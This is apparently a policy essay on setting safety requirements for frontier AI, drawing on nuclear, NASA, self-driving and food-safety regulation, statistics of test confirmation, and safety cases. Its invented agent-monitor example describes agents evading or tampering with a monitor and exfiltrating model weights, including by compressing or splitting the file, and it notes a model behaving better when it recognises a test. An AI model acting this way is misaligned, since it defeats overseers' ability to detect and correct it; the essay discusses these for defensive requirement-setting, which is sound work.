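| Yearly dose to a person outside the site in normal operation | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv |
| Yearly chance that accidents at the site kill a particular person outside it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The two dose levels in the middle column are also legal limits. ONR expects any new plant to meet the two accident levels, although they are not legal limits.

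The level and the objective differ by a factor of 20 to 100, and the plant's operator cannot simply pick a point between them. British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a rule much like NASA's. The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. Under this test, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

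Suppose that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people, and that a better valve would cut the chance to 1 in 50,000. Over the 40 years that the plant has left, the valve would save on average

10 deaths × 40 years × (0.0001 − 0.00002) = 0.032 lives.

If the government values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £64,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a valve that cost £100,000. The law gives safety more weight than that test does. It sets no fixed multiple, but a factor of ten would oblige the operator to buy the valve at any price up to £640,000.

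ONR's inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements once a plant reaches the objective, and turn to other work. The operator must still make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable, but may be justified in stopping short of the objective if everything that would close the gap costs far too much. ONR therefore uses the objective to decide where inspectors should spend their time, whereas buyers in defence procurement use it to decide when to stop paying for improvements.

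ALARP is harder to apply to an immature method because it requires estimating how much risk each precaution removes. The valve's figures come from decades of reactor operation, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much a second classifier reduces the chance that a chatbot helps someone make a weapon. British operators start with established good practice and calculate mainly for risks it doesn't cover, but frontier AI has little established practice to start from.

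### The 1-in-270 requirement for commercial crews

NASA also sets both a minimum threshold and a longer-term goal. When it hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it required that the calculated chance of losing the crew on a 210-day mission be no more than 1 in 270. Its longer-term goal was 1 in 750. NASA estimated that the space shuttle's risk was about 1 in 90 at the end of its career, on missions that lasted only about two weeks.

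By early 2017 NASA's outside safety advisers were warning that both companies were struggling to reach the figure. The main problem was small pieces of rock and debris, which could hit a capsule during its months at the station and damage the heat shield it needs to return. More shielding would have added weight and time.

NASA kept the 1 in 270 limit for the mission as a whole but accepted a risk of 1 in 200 from the spacecraft alone. Operational measures, such as inspecting the docked capsule for damage, therefore had to remove about a quarter of the risk (from 0.50% to 0.37%). This was reasonable, provided that the inspections do find that much of the damage. AI developers can similarly count the combined effect of a filter, a monitor and the suspension of suspect accounts. Whoever sets the requirement should then ask for separate evidence on each measure, because it is tempting to assume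 that the least tested one will provide whatever risk reduction the others don't.

Before SpaceX's capsule first carried a crew in May 2020, its estimated risk of losing the crew was 1 in 276. This met the 1 in 270 threshold by a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in such a calculation. GAO had complained in 2018 that NASA had no consistent way to calculate the figure. Boeing's Starliner had a better estimate, 1 in 295, when it first carried astronauts in June 2024, but several thrusters failed on the way to the station and helium leaked from its propulsion system. NASA could not settle how risky the return would be, so it brought the capsule back empty, and it landed safely. One flight cannot refute an estimate of 1 in 295, but NASA was right not to rely on that estimate alone when deciding how to bring the crew home.

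### Four ways to arrive at the minimum

Most minimum thresholds are based on the risk that people will tolerate, the best current practice, parity with an existing system, or what is technically feasible. These bases often lead to similar thresholds when methods are mature, but they can lead to very different ones when methods are immature. The choice of basis then largely determines how strict the requirement is.

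ONR's accident levels are based on tolerable risk. Whoever sets the requirement decides how much harm is acceptable, then works out the performance needed to keep harm below that amount. Of the four bases, only this one starts from the level of safety needed, so immature methods may well fall short of the resulting figure. The figure may also be impossible to check, because the link between the safeguard's performance and the harm is a guess. The calculation is still worth doing, because without it nobody knows how far short the available methods fall.

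American air pollution law uses a precise version of best current practice. For most large categories of existing plants that emit toxic chemicals, the minimum is the average emission control achieved by the best-performing 12%. Such a minimum is achievable because some plants already meet it, and it gets stricter as the leaders improve if the regulator keeps it up to date. But in an immature field, even the best performers may be inadequate. There are also very few frontier AI developers. If there were five, 12% would be less than one company, so a single leader would in effect set the rule for its competitors and might hesitate to publish a better result.

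Parity means that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses this standard, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Parity is attractive when the new methods are immature because the required figure comes from experience with the old system. It works badly if nothing comparable exists, and the unit of comparison must be chosen carefully. Suppose a company's human staff break its access rules once in 10,000 tasks, and its AI agents break them at the same rate. If the agents carry out a hundred times as many tasks, they will break the rules a hundred times as often, so parity per task would allow a large increase in total risk.

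Minimums in defence are usually based on what is technically feasible, so suppliers can meet them. When a method is immature, though, the feasible level is uncertain, and most of the people who know enough to estimate it have an interest in the answer. Developers who will have to comply tend to give low estimates, while companies that hope to sell the safeguard tend to give high ones.

It is best to start by calculating the figure from tolerable risk and writing it down, even if nobody can reach it yet. If the binding minimum has to come from feasibility or current practice, the requirement should include both figures. The difference between them is the risk the setter has chosen to accept, and readers can then question that choice.

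### A monitor for AI agents

Suppose a company lets AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, work inside its computer network. The company wants a monitor that detects when an agent takes an unauthorized action. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Entry | Agent monitor |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Detection of unauthorised actions by AI agents |
| Measure | Share of incidents in which an alert that identifies the agent and the action reaches the person on duty within the time limit |
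| Conditions | The model and tools now in use; 200,000 tasks a day; any hour of the week; agents that know about the monitor and try to evade it, alone or together; outgoing traffic capped at 1 gigabit per second |
| Minimum threshold | 95% within 30 minutes, in each class of incident; no more than 1 false alarm per 100,000 tasks |
| Objective | 99.9% within one minute; no more than 1 false alarm per million tasks |
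| Date | 1 July 2027, and again before any new model goes into use |
| Evidence | Incidents that an independent team plants in the working system without warning the monitor's operators, together with records of real incidents |

An action is unauthorised if it falls outside the permissions that the company recorded before the task began, whether or not it does any harm. Without that record, the developer and the tester will argue about which actions were authorised. An incident is a connected series of unauthorised actions, by one agent or several, and it counts once. If each action counted separately, a monitor that caught one agent opening 500 forbidden files but missed another sending a single file to a stranger would score 99.8%. The clock starts at the first unauthorised action and stops when a person receives the alert, so an unread log entry doesn't stop it.

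The minimum is 95% because the company expects 40 serious incidents a year and has decided it can tolerate two of them, or 5%, going unnoticed for more than half an hour. A 95% minimum becomes too low as the company grows. If it runs ten times as many agents and has 400 incidents, a monitor that catches 95% will miss 20. To keep the number at two, the minimum would have to rise to 99.5%. It is safer to write the requirement as a tolerable number of missed incidents and recalculate the percentage every few months.

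The 30-minute limit depends on how fast the damage happens. One of the company's worst fears is an agent copying the weights of its best model to an outside computer. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so at the outgoing traffic cap of 1 gigabit per second the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. At 30 minutes, when the alert arrives, the agent has sent less than a quarter of the file. The limit makes sense only while the cap is in place, which is why the cap is among the conditions. An agent can delete a customer database in seconds, too fast for an alert to a human to save it. The company should write a separate requirement for actions like that, with a safeguard that prevents them.

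False alarms need a separate limit because a monitor that flagged every task would catch every incident. With 200,000 tasks a day, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 2,000 false alerts, which would take 500 hours of staff time a day at 15 minutes each. The limit of 1 in 100,000 allows two false alerts a day, or 730 a year, while the monitor catches about 38 real incidents a year. Only about one alert in 20 is then real, so staff may still grow careless. At the objective, more than a third of alerts would be real.

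The minimum applies to each class of incident separately because an average can hide the worst failures. If 4% of incidents involve an agent tampering with the monitor, the monitor could miss all of them and still catch 96% of all incidents.

Engineers then have to divide the requirement among the monitor's parts. The Defense Acquisition University warns that no part of a system may have a tolerance as wide as that of the whole. Suppose the logs record 97% of incidents and the software that reads them recognises 97% of those. Each part exceeds 95%, but together they catch only 94.1% (0.97 × 0.97), so the monitor fails the requirement. Engineers have to divide the half hour in the same way, perhaps with five minutes for the logs to arrive, ten for the analysis, ten for the alert to reach someone, and five in reserve.

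Since the requirement covers both accuracy and speed, one monitor might pass by catching 99.9% of incidents within 25 minutes, and another by catching 96% within ten seconds. The setter should state which is preferable before developers start work. For theft of the weights, the slower monitor is better, because 25 minutes is soon enough and the slower monitor misses far fewer attempts. This preference doesn't settle how much more to pay for the slower monitor, how long to wait for it, or how many planted incidents to use to tell a 95% monitor from a 90% one.

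### Common faults

Vague attributes are the most common fault. "The developer shall maintain robust oversight of its agents" has no measure, no conditions and no figure, so a developer with one engineer and a dashboard can claim to comply. When a method is immature, setters often write like this on purpose, hoping the meaning will become clear later. It is more honest to define the measure now and leave the figure blank, with a date for filling it in. Developers can then at least start to collect comparable results.

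Requirements usually end up with too many minimums when committees write them. The security team adds one for encrypted logs, the lawyers add one for how long to keep them, and the operations team adds one for the layout of the alerts, each reasonable by itself. For each minimum, the setter can ask whether they would keep the agents switched off if the monitor missed only that one. If not, it should become something the developer can trade off. Otherwise the setter will have to waive it at the first difficulty, and developers will learn that minimums are negotiable.

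People who set requirements also write objectives that nobody would pay for, often by adding another nine to a percentage. In the example, moving from 95% to 99.9% catches about two more incidents a year, while moving from 99.9% to 99.99% catches one more every 28 years. That might be worth a great deal if a single missed incident could be a catastrophe, but in that case the 95% minimum was far too low. The one-minute objective also has little value if the person on duty takes ten minutes to respond to an alert. Cutting the delay from two minutes to one is worth paying for only if the monitor can also suspend the agent automatically, which the requirement doesn't call for.

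## Setting a level that tests can confirm

Suppose the independent team plants 20 incidents in the company's network and the agent monitor catches them all. A monitor that misses one incident in ten would also catch all 20 about one time in eight. The company's monitor may meet its 95% minimum, but 20 trials are too few to show it. A stricter minimum takes even more trials to confirm, so the company could have a monitor that catches 99.9% of incidents and be unable to afford the trials needed to show it. Those who set the minimum should therefore work out how many trials are needed to confirm it before they commit to it.

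### The zero-failure bound

If a monitor misses a share p of incidents, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the miss rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

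p ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor gets through 100 trials without a miss, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3%. This means that a monitor with a higher miss rate would get through all 100 trials without a miss less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular monitor has a 95% chance of having a miss rate that low, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew about the monitor beforehand.

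The monitor's minimum allows a miss rate of 5%. Confirming it takes 59 trials without a miss by the exact formula, or 60 by the approximation. Confirming the objective, a miss rate of 0.1%, takes about 3,000. If the team can plant ten incidents a week, that is six weeks of testing for the minimum and nearly six years for the objective. The minimum applies to each class of incident separately, so five classes would need 295 trials. Real incidents add little evidence, since the company expects only 40 a year and may never hear about the ones the monitor missed.

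The limit on false alarms is much easier to confirm because every ordinary task is a trial. At 200,000 tasks a day, a day and a half without a false alarm is enough to show a rate below 1 in 100,000.

Good monitors will often fail a test that allows no misses. One that misses 2% of incidents, which is better than the minimum requires, has only a 30% chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. To have a 95% chance of passing, a monitor would have to miss fewer than 1 in 1,150 incidents, so the developer would in effect have to build to the objective. The remedy is to run more trials and allow some misses. A test of 181 trials that allows up to four misses is equally strict for a monitor at the 5% limit, and the 2% monitor has a 70% chance of passing it.

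The requirement should also oblige the developer to report every attempt at the test, because retakes raise the chance of a pass. A monitor with a miss rate of exactly 5% has about an even chance of passing the 59-trial test at least once in 14 attempts.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago, with much lower failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, there is about a one in ten chance that such a system will fail at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

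Littlewood and Strigini considered a program about which we know only that it has run for t hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. For an even chance of another billion hours, a tester would have to see it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

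The same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA published a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

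Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each repair brings a smaller improvement and the next fault takes longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, increasing the amount of testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures.

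Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which matches the result reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, according to GlobalSpec, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Some of the comparisons Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles.

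When testing cannot confirm a figure, a regulator may keep the figure and check something else. The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit on software errors because its writers did not trust any method of estimating them. It relied on good development practice instead. In Littlewood and Strigini's paraphrase of this position, the failure probability must be very low, but because nobody can prove that it is, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it required a filter to stop 99.999% of attacks and then accepted a description of the developer's test procedures as proof.

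Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made it practical to simulate far more tests, but trust in the results then depended on the simulator and on the program that marks the answers. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them. How much anyone can prove depends on the system and the available evidence, so whoever sets a requirement has to redo the calculation for each safeguard.

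### What can stand in for more trials

One substitute is a good record with similar products. If a developer's last ten filters all met their requirements, and the tester knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. That is useful, but well short of near certainty. The formula also assumes that the new filter resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

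Setters should give credit for redundancy only as far as tests on the combined system support it. Suppose that a filter and a monitor each miss 1 attack in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same attack only once in 10,000, and a few hundred trials on each part seem to replace 30,000 trials on the whole. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A filter and a monitor that both rely on the same language model probably share many weaknesses. If every attack that gets past one also gets past the other, the combined miss rate is still 1 in 100.

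It may be better to require less of the software. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate equipment. In the monitor example, the cap on outgoing traffic provides this kind of separate protection. It slows the theft of the weights whether or not the monitor works, and engineers can check it directly.

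Developers can also limit exposure at first and extend it as the evidence grows. The company in the example tolerates two missed incidents a year. If it expects N incidents a year, the miss rate must stay below 2/N, and by the 3/n rule it needs about 1.5 × N clean trials to show this. With 40 incidents a year it needs 60 trials, and with 400 it needs 600. The company could give its agents more work only as clean trials accumulate, so that a small pilot can't justify a much larger release.

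Some doubt remains at every stage. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes how allowing imperfect cars on the road might improve them sooner and save more lives overall, although early crashes could provoke a backlash that stops the industry. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems might enter service under less strict requirements, if people treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. Engineers should not have to overstate the test results to make the risk look smaller.

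### Attackers, new models and recognised tests

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI safeguards. If the 59 planted incidents are variations on three tricks, the test has in effect only three independent trials, and catching all three is compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%.

The bound is even less useful against attackers, because they do not pick their requests at random. Suppose a filter lets through 1 harmful request in 1,000. Someone who asks once will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who automates 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. If the wording that got through keeps working, the filter's miss rate against it is 100%. This helps explain how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues could defeat defences that had done well when first tested.

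For safeguards against determined people, counting attackers makes more sense than counting requests. A requirement could state that no team of a given skill gets through within 100 hours. If 20 such teams try and all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of similar teams would succeed. That limit is high, but it describes the danger better than a success rate across thousands of requests that nobody adapted to get past the safeguards. It applies only to teams like those tested, and better attack tools will make it out of date.

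Earlier test results become less informative when the company changes its model. A monitor may have caught 500 incidents in a row with the old agent, but a more capable agent may hide its actions in ways the old one couldn't. Some of the earlier evidence carries over, but nobody knows how much. If the company changes its model every four months and plants ten incidents a week, it can run about 170 trials on each model. Even if the monitor catches every incident, the company cannot show a miss rate much below 1.8%, so it will never confirm the 0.1% objective from tests on one model. It could plant more incidents, keep each model for longer, or choose a less strict objective that it can check.

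More trials do not help if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, as OpenAI's o3 did. Even 3,000 trials without a failure may then be no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The team can avoid part of this problem by planting incidents, instructing an agent to break the rules and checking whether the monitor detects it. But an agent that follows such instructions may be easier to catch than one that has its own reason to hide. Testers can also copy real tasks closely, look for signs that the model suspects a test, and report results with and without those cases. Even with all these methods, they cannot give a percentage as firm as the one for false alarms.

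### Numerical limits on risk

A miss rate is useful for setting a requirement only if someone can connect it to harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that companies and regulators start by stating how much harm they will accept. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a given number of percentage points. A risk threshold is therefore different from a capability threshold or a minimum threshold, though it can help to set both.

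The authors recommend using a risk model, which sets out the steps between an ability and the harm, to derive the capability threshold from the risk threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If five groups a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, a model that raises each group's chance by 20% adds the full 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold should then be no higher than the level of ability that produces this increase. If only one group a year tries, the model could double that group's chance without exceeding the limit.

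The example shows why Koessler and colleagues do not want decisions to rest on these figures alone. A small change in a number that nobody knows well moves the limit from 1.2 to 2. Intelligence agencies may have some idea how many groups are trying, while AI companies know more about what their models can do, so neither has all the information. There are also few past incidents to learn from, and the worst events are the rarest. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. If an estimate exceeds the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out further evaluations, but it would not automatically have to stop.

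Koessler and colleagues discuss several other objections. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes one easy to defend. They suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each step, so that no single assessor controls the total. A general-purpose model also has countless effects, many of them beyond its developer's control, so whoever sets the level has to specify which harms count. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In the industries and countries the paper cites, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this choice, without stating it, whenever they release a model.

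The baseline may be an even bigger problem. If each company measures the risk its model adds to a world that already contains its rivals' models, every company can report a small increase while the total risk keeps rising. A regulator should set one baseline for all of them.

A limit that only informs decisions can still improve them. If the company sets it before testing the model, the company will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable. But it can still consider the risk estimate and go ahead anyway. To make that harder, a regulator could require the company to include the estimate, its range and any reasons for overriding it in the safety case.

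### A trial of AI help for novices

The risk model needs a figure for how much AI helps people who lack expertise. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tried to measure something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

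The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The only instructions they received were the goal of each task and safety training. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

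The trial was large for its kind, but the tasks were too hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

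Some of the other results favoured AI. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the study's most informative figure, but it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance because they did it after seeing the data.

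The evidence was also going out of date before the trial ended. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had replaced the models participants had used for most of the summer. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Better models might help more, and so might more practice, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI.

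Shorter tasks and measures of partial progress would give future trials more successes to count, which would narrow their ranges sooner. But these tasks and measures would also be further removed from the harm that the setter cares about. Even a quick trial may leave what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", so the requirement should specify in advance how to treat an inconclusive result. Suppose a regulator applied the invented example's limits of 1.2 and 2 to the combined estimate, whose range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both. If the regulator requires the whole range to lie below the limit, the developer fails under either limit and has to add safeguards or pay for a better trial. If the regulator acts only when the whole range lies above the limit, the developer may proceed under either limit, and the public bears the risk until there is better evidence.

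## Choosing between required outcomes, procedures and safety arguments

The agent monitor's 95% minimum prescribes an outcome, and confirming an outcome can take more trials than a company can run before it changes its model. The setter could instead name the monitor that the company must install, require a procedure for finding and controlling risks, or ask for a safety case. The setter needs some knowledge to write any of these four kinds of requirement, and in an immature field that knowledge may not exist yet.

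### What the setter must know

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or steps the firm must use. A performance-based rule specifies the result. A management-based rule applies earlier, when the firm plans its work, and requires it to analyse its own hazards and decide how to control them. Safety cases, which are not part of this scheme, are closest to management-based rules because the developer does the analysis, but the developer must also convince a reviewer that the result is safe enough.

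| Form | Version for the company's AI agents | What the setter must know | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Run a named monitor on every agent | Which method works for every developer, and for how long | The method goes out of date or doesn't suit some developers | Developers that comply fully still have incidents |
| Outcome | Catch 95% of incidents within 30 minutes | What to measure and how to confirm it | The test differs from real use, or nobody can run enough trials | Incidents follow good test results, or the results stay inconclusive |
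| Procedure | List the hazards, control them, keep records and correct mistakes | What competent planning looks like | The developer plans for show, or leaves out hazards that cost too much to fix | The records look tidy until an audit or accident reveals a missing hazard |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the agents are acceptably safe in this network | Enough to find the holes in an expert's argument | The developer collects only favourable evidence and the reviewer can't tell | An independent team, or an accident, finds a route to harm that the case dismissed |

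Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends mainly on two conditions. A regulator can require an outcome if it can easily measure results, or a method if firms work in much the same way and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for management-based rules, because firms know far more about their own risks than the regulator does.

The most serious AI risks meet neither condition. Catastrophes are too rare for regulators to measure safety by counting them, as Coglianese and Lazer found with chemical accidents. Frontier developers probably resemble one another more than food processors do, but their technology changes every few months. If a binding rule had required one of the twelve defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested, developers would have had to keep running it after attackers had learned to defeat it, and they would have had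 little reason to pay for a better one.

Requirements are easier to set for other parts of AI safety. A tester can confirm the monitor's false alarm rate in a day and a half, so whoever sets the requirements can prescribe that outcome. They can also prescribe a method, such as limiting how many people can access the model's weights, because restricting access is an established precaution in other industries.

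### What happened when meat plants wrote their own plans

American food inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't detect bacteria. In the 1990s regulators adopted a management-based system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under it, a meat plant draws a flow chart of its process and lists what could go wrong at each stage. It picks the points where it can control a hazard, such as a cooking step, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. It then monitors those points, corrects any breach and keeps records for the inspectors.

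The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviewed 47 of the plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. In 42 cases the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. USDA had inspectors permanently at the plants, but they could only check whether a plant followed its plan, not judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review every plan.

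Fish processors had less supervision. The Food and Drug Administration visited each processor once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply.

Even so, USDA found that Salmonella in meat became about 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer regard such before-and-after comparisons as limited evidence. USDA had set limits on Salmonella and *E. coli* alongside HACCP, so some of the improvement may be due to these required outcomes. It seems that badly executed plans can still do some good, and that a regulator should add a required outcome wherever it can measure one.

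The most worrying weakness of management-based rules is that firms can hide what they know. The rules rely on firms' expertise to find hazards that an inspector would miss, but those hazards are also the easiest to leave out of a plan. An AI developer that discovers an easy way to get around its own monitor would be tempted to leave that out too.

AI regulators have one advantage over food inspectors, which is that they would oversee only a handful of frontier developers. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance and the United States did not, a difference Coglianese and Lazer attribute to resources. An AI regulator could review every frontier developer's plan before the developer acts on it, if the regulator can hire people who understand the plans.

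### When a firm will carry out its plan

Some rules require only a plan. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less, but they don't have to act on the results. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of those projects saved money.

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to explain when this works. A firm learns whether carrying out a plan would make or lose money only after it has planned. Without regulation, it plans if the expected gain from carrying out the plan is greater than the cost of planning, and it carries out the plan if doing so turns out to be profitable. The Massachusetts law is for cases where firms wouldn't plan on their own but would profit from carrying out the plans they made. When firms wouldn't plan on their own and would lose money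 by carrying out their plans, the regulator has to enforce both stages. Coglianese and Lazer think this is the most common situation, and it probably is in AI too, since safeguards use computing power, turn away some legitimate customers and delay releases.

Enforcing only the second stage can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value becomes

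0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

and the firm is better off not looking. A law that holds AI companies to whatever safety policies they choose to publish could have the same effect. They would comply most easily by promising very little, so the law also has to specify what the policy must cover.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin with broad principles and make them more specific as practices become established. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, and a limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule. For AI, a principle might be that frontier systems must be safe and secure, while a rule might name the protocol for testing a model before release. Developers decide how to follow a principle, and the regulator judges case by case whether they have done so.

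The argument for principles over specific rules is that a regulator cannot write a good rule without knowing which behaviour reduces the risk, and for many AI practices nobody knows this yet. Developers employ the people most likely to find out, and also have the models and the money. A premature rule could tie developers to an ineffective measure, whereas a principle leaves them free to invent a better one.

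Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to make companies spend too little on safety, so they don't trust developers to do this unsupervised. They want regulators to have access to the developers' information and the power to correct bad practices. They suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. They also want independent organisations to test the models and audit the companies, and governments to recruit experts urgently.

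Policymakers would move to rules one requirement at a time, depending on whether people understand the risk and know what reduces it, and on how much companies need legal certainty. Some rules are possible already, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models. Schuett and colleagues would consider a more rule-heavy approach if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could describe them, if people outside the companies could develop safety measures equally well, and if legal certainty were a major aim. In 2024, they did not think these conditions were met.

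American nuclear regulation went the other way, beginning with detailed rules and, from the 1990s, relying more on principles. But its regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry they regulate.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that judging a company's practices is easier than specifying them. This is often true, but the meat inspectors couldn't judge the plants' plans either. If an AI regulator can't tell a good safety policy from a bad one, the developer in effect decides what "safe" means, and the public may wrongly believe that somebody else has checked the policy.

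Another danger is that the principles never become rules. Schuett and colleagues expect rules to replace them as best practices emerge and regulators build capacity, but both could take indefinitely long. Companies that prefer flexibility have a reason to describe every practice as unsettled, and a legislature can understaff the regulator. After a few years, investors and customers will also have got used to the vague principles.

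A setter can reduce this danger by giving each principle an expiry date. For example, a law could give the regulator two years to publish a specific rule for protecting model weights from criminal groups, or to explain publicly why it can't. If it did neither, a fallback would apply, such as the strictest protection that any large developer already uses. Readiness levels could help set the dates. Protection against criminal groups is at about level 8, so a rule could come soon. Methods for removing deception that a model conceals are at about level 3, so a detailed rule for them would be little more than a guess.

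### How a safety case works

Safety cases have been common in Britain for decades, beginning with the nuclear industry in 1965. The developer makes a claim about safety, explains why it should be true, and supports each step of the explanation with evidence. For the company with the AI agents, a small part of a case might look like this:

- **Claim:** No agent can copy the weights of the company's best model to an outside computer before somebody stops it.
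- **Argument:** With the traffic cap in place, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds. The monitor alerts the person on duty within 30 minutes, and that person cuts the connection within another ten. By then the agent has sent 30% of the file, which is too little to run the model.
- **Evidence:** measurements of the cap under heavy load, results from planted incidents, and timed drills with the night staff.

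A good reviewer would soon find problems. The claim covers every agent, but the tests support a detection rate of about 95%. An agent might compress the file or send it in small pieces over several weeks. None of the evidence shows that an agent can't raise the cap. The company would have to narrow its claim, add a safeguard or find more evidence.

A written safety argument is attractive in an immature field mainly because it shows the reviewer what the company has assumed. A test result of 95% would not by itself reveal the problem with the cap. Whoever sets the requirement needn't know in advance which safeguard is best or what figure it can achieve, and the developer must show that the system is safe. But the reviewer needs enough expertise to think of objections that the developer missed or preferred not to raise.

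### Doubts about safety cases for AI

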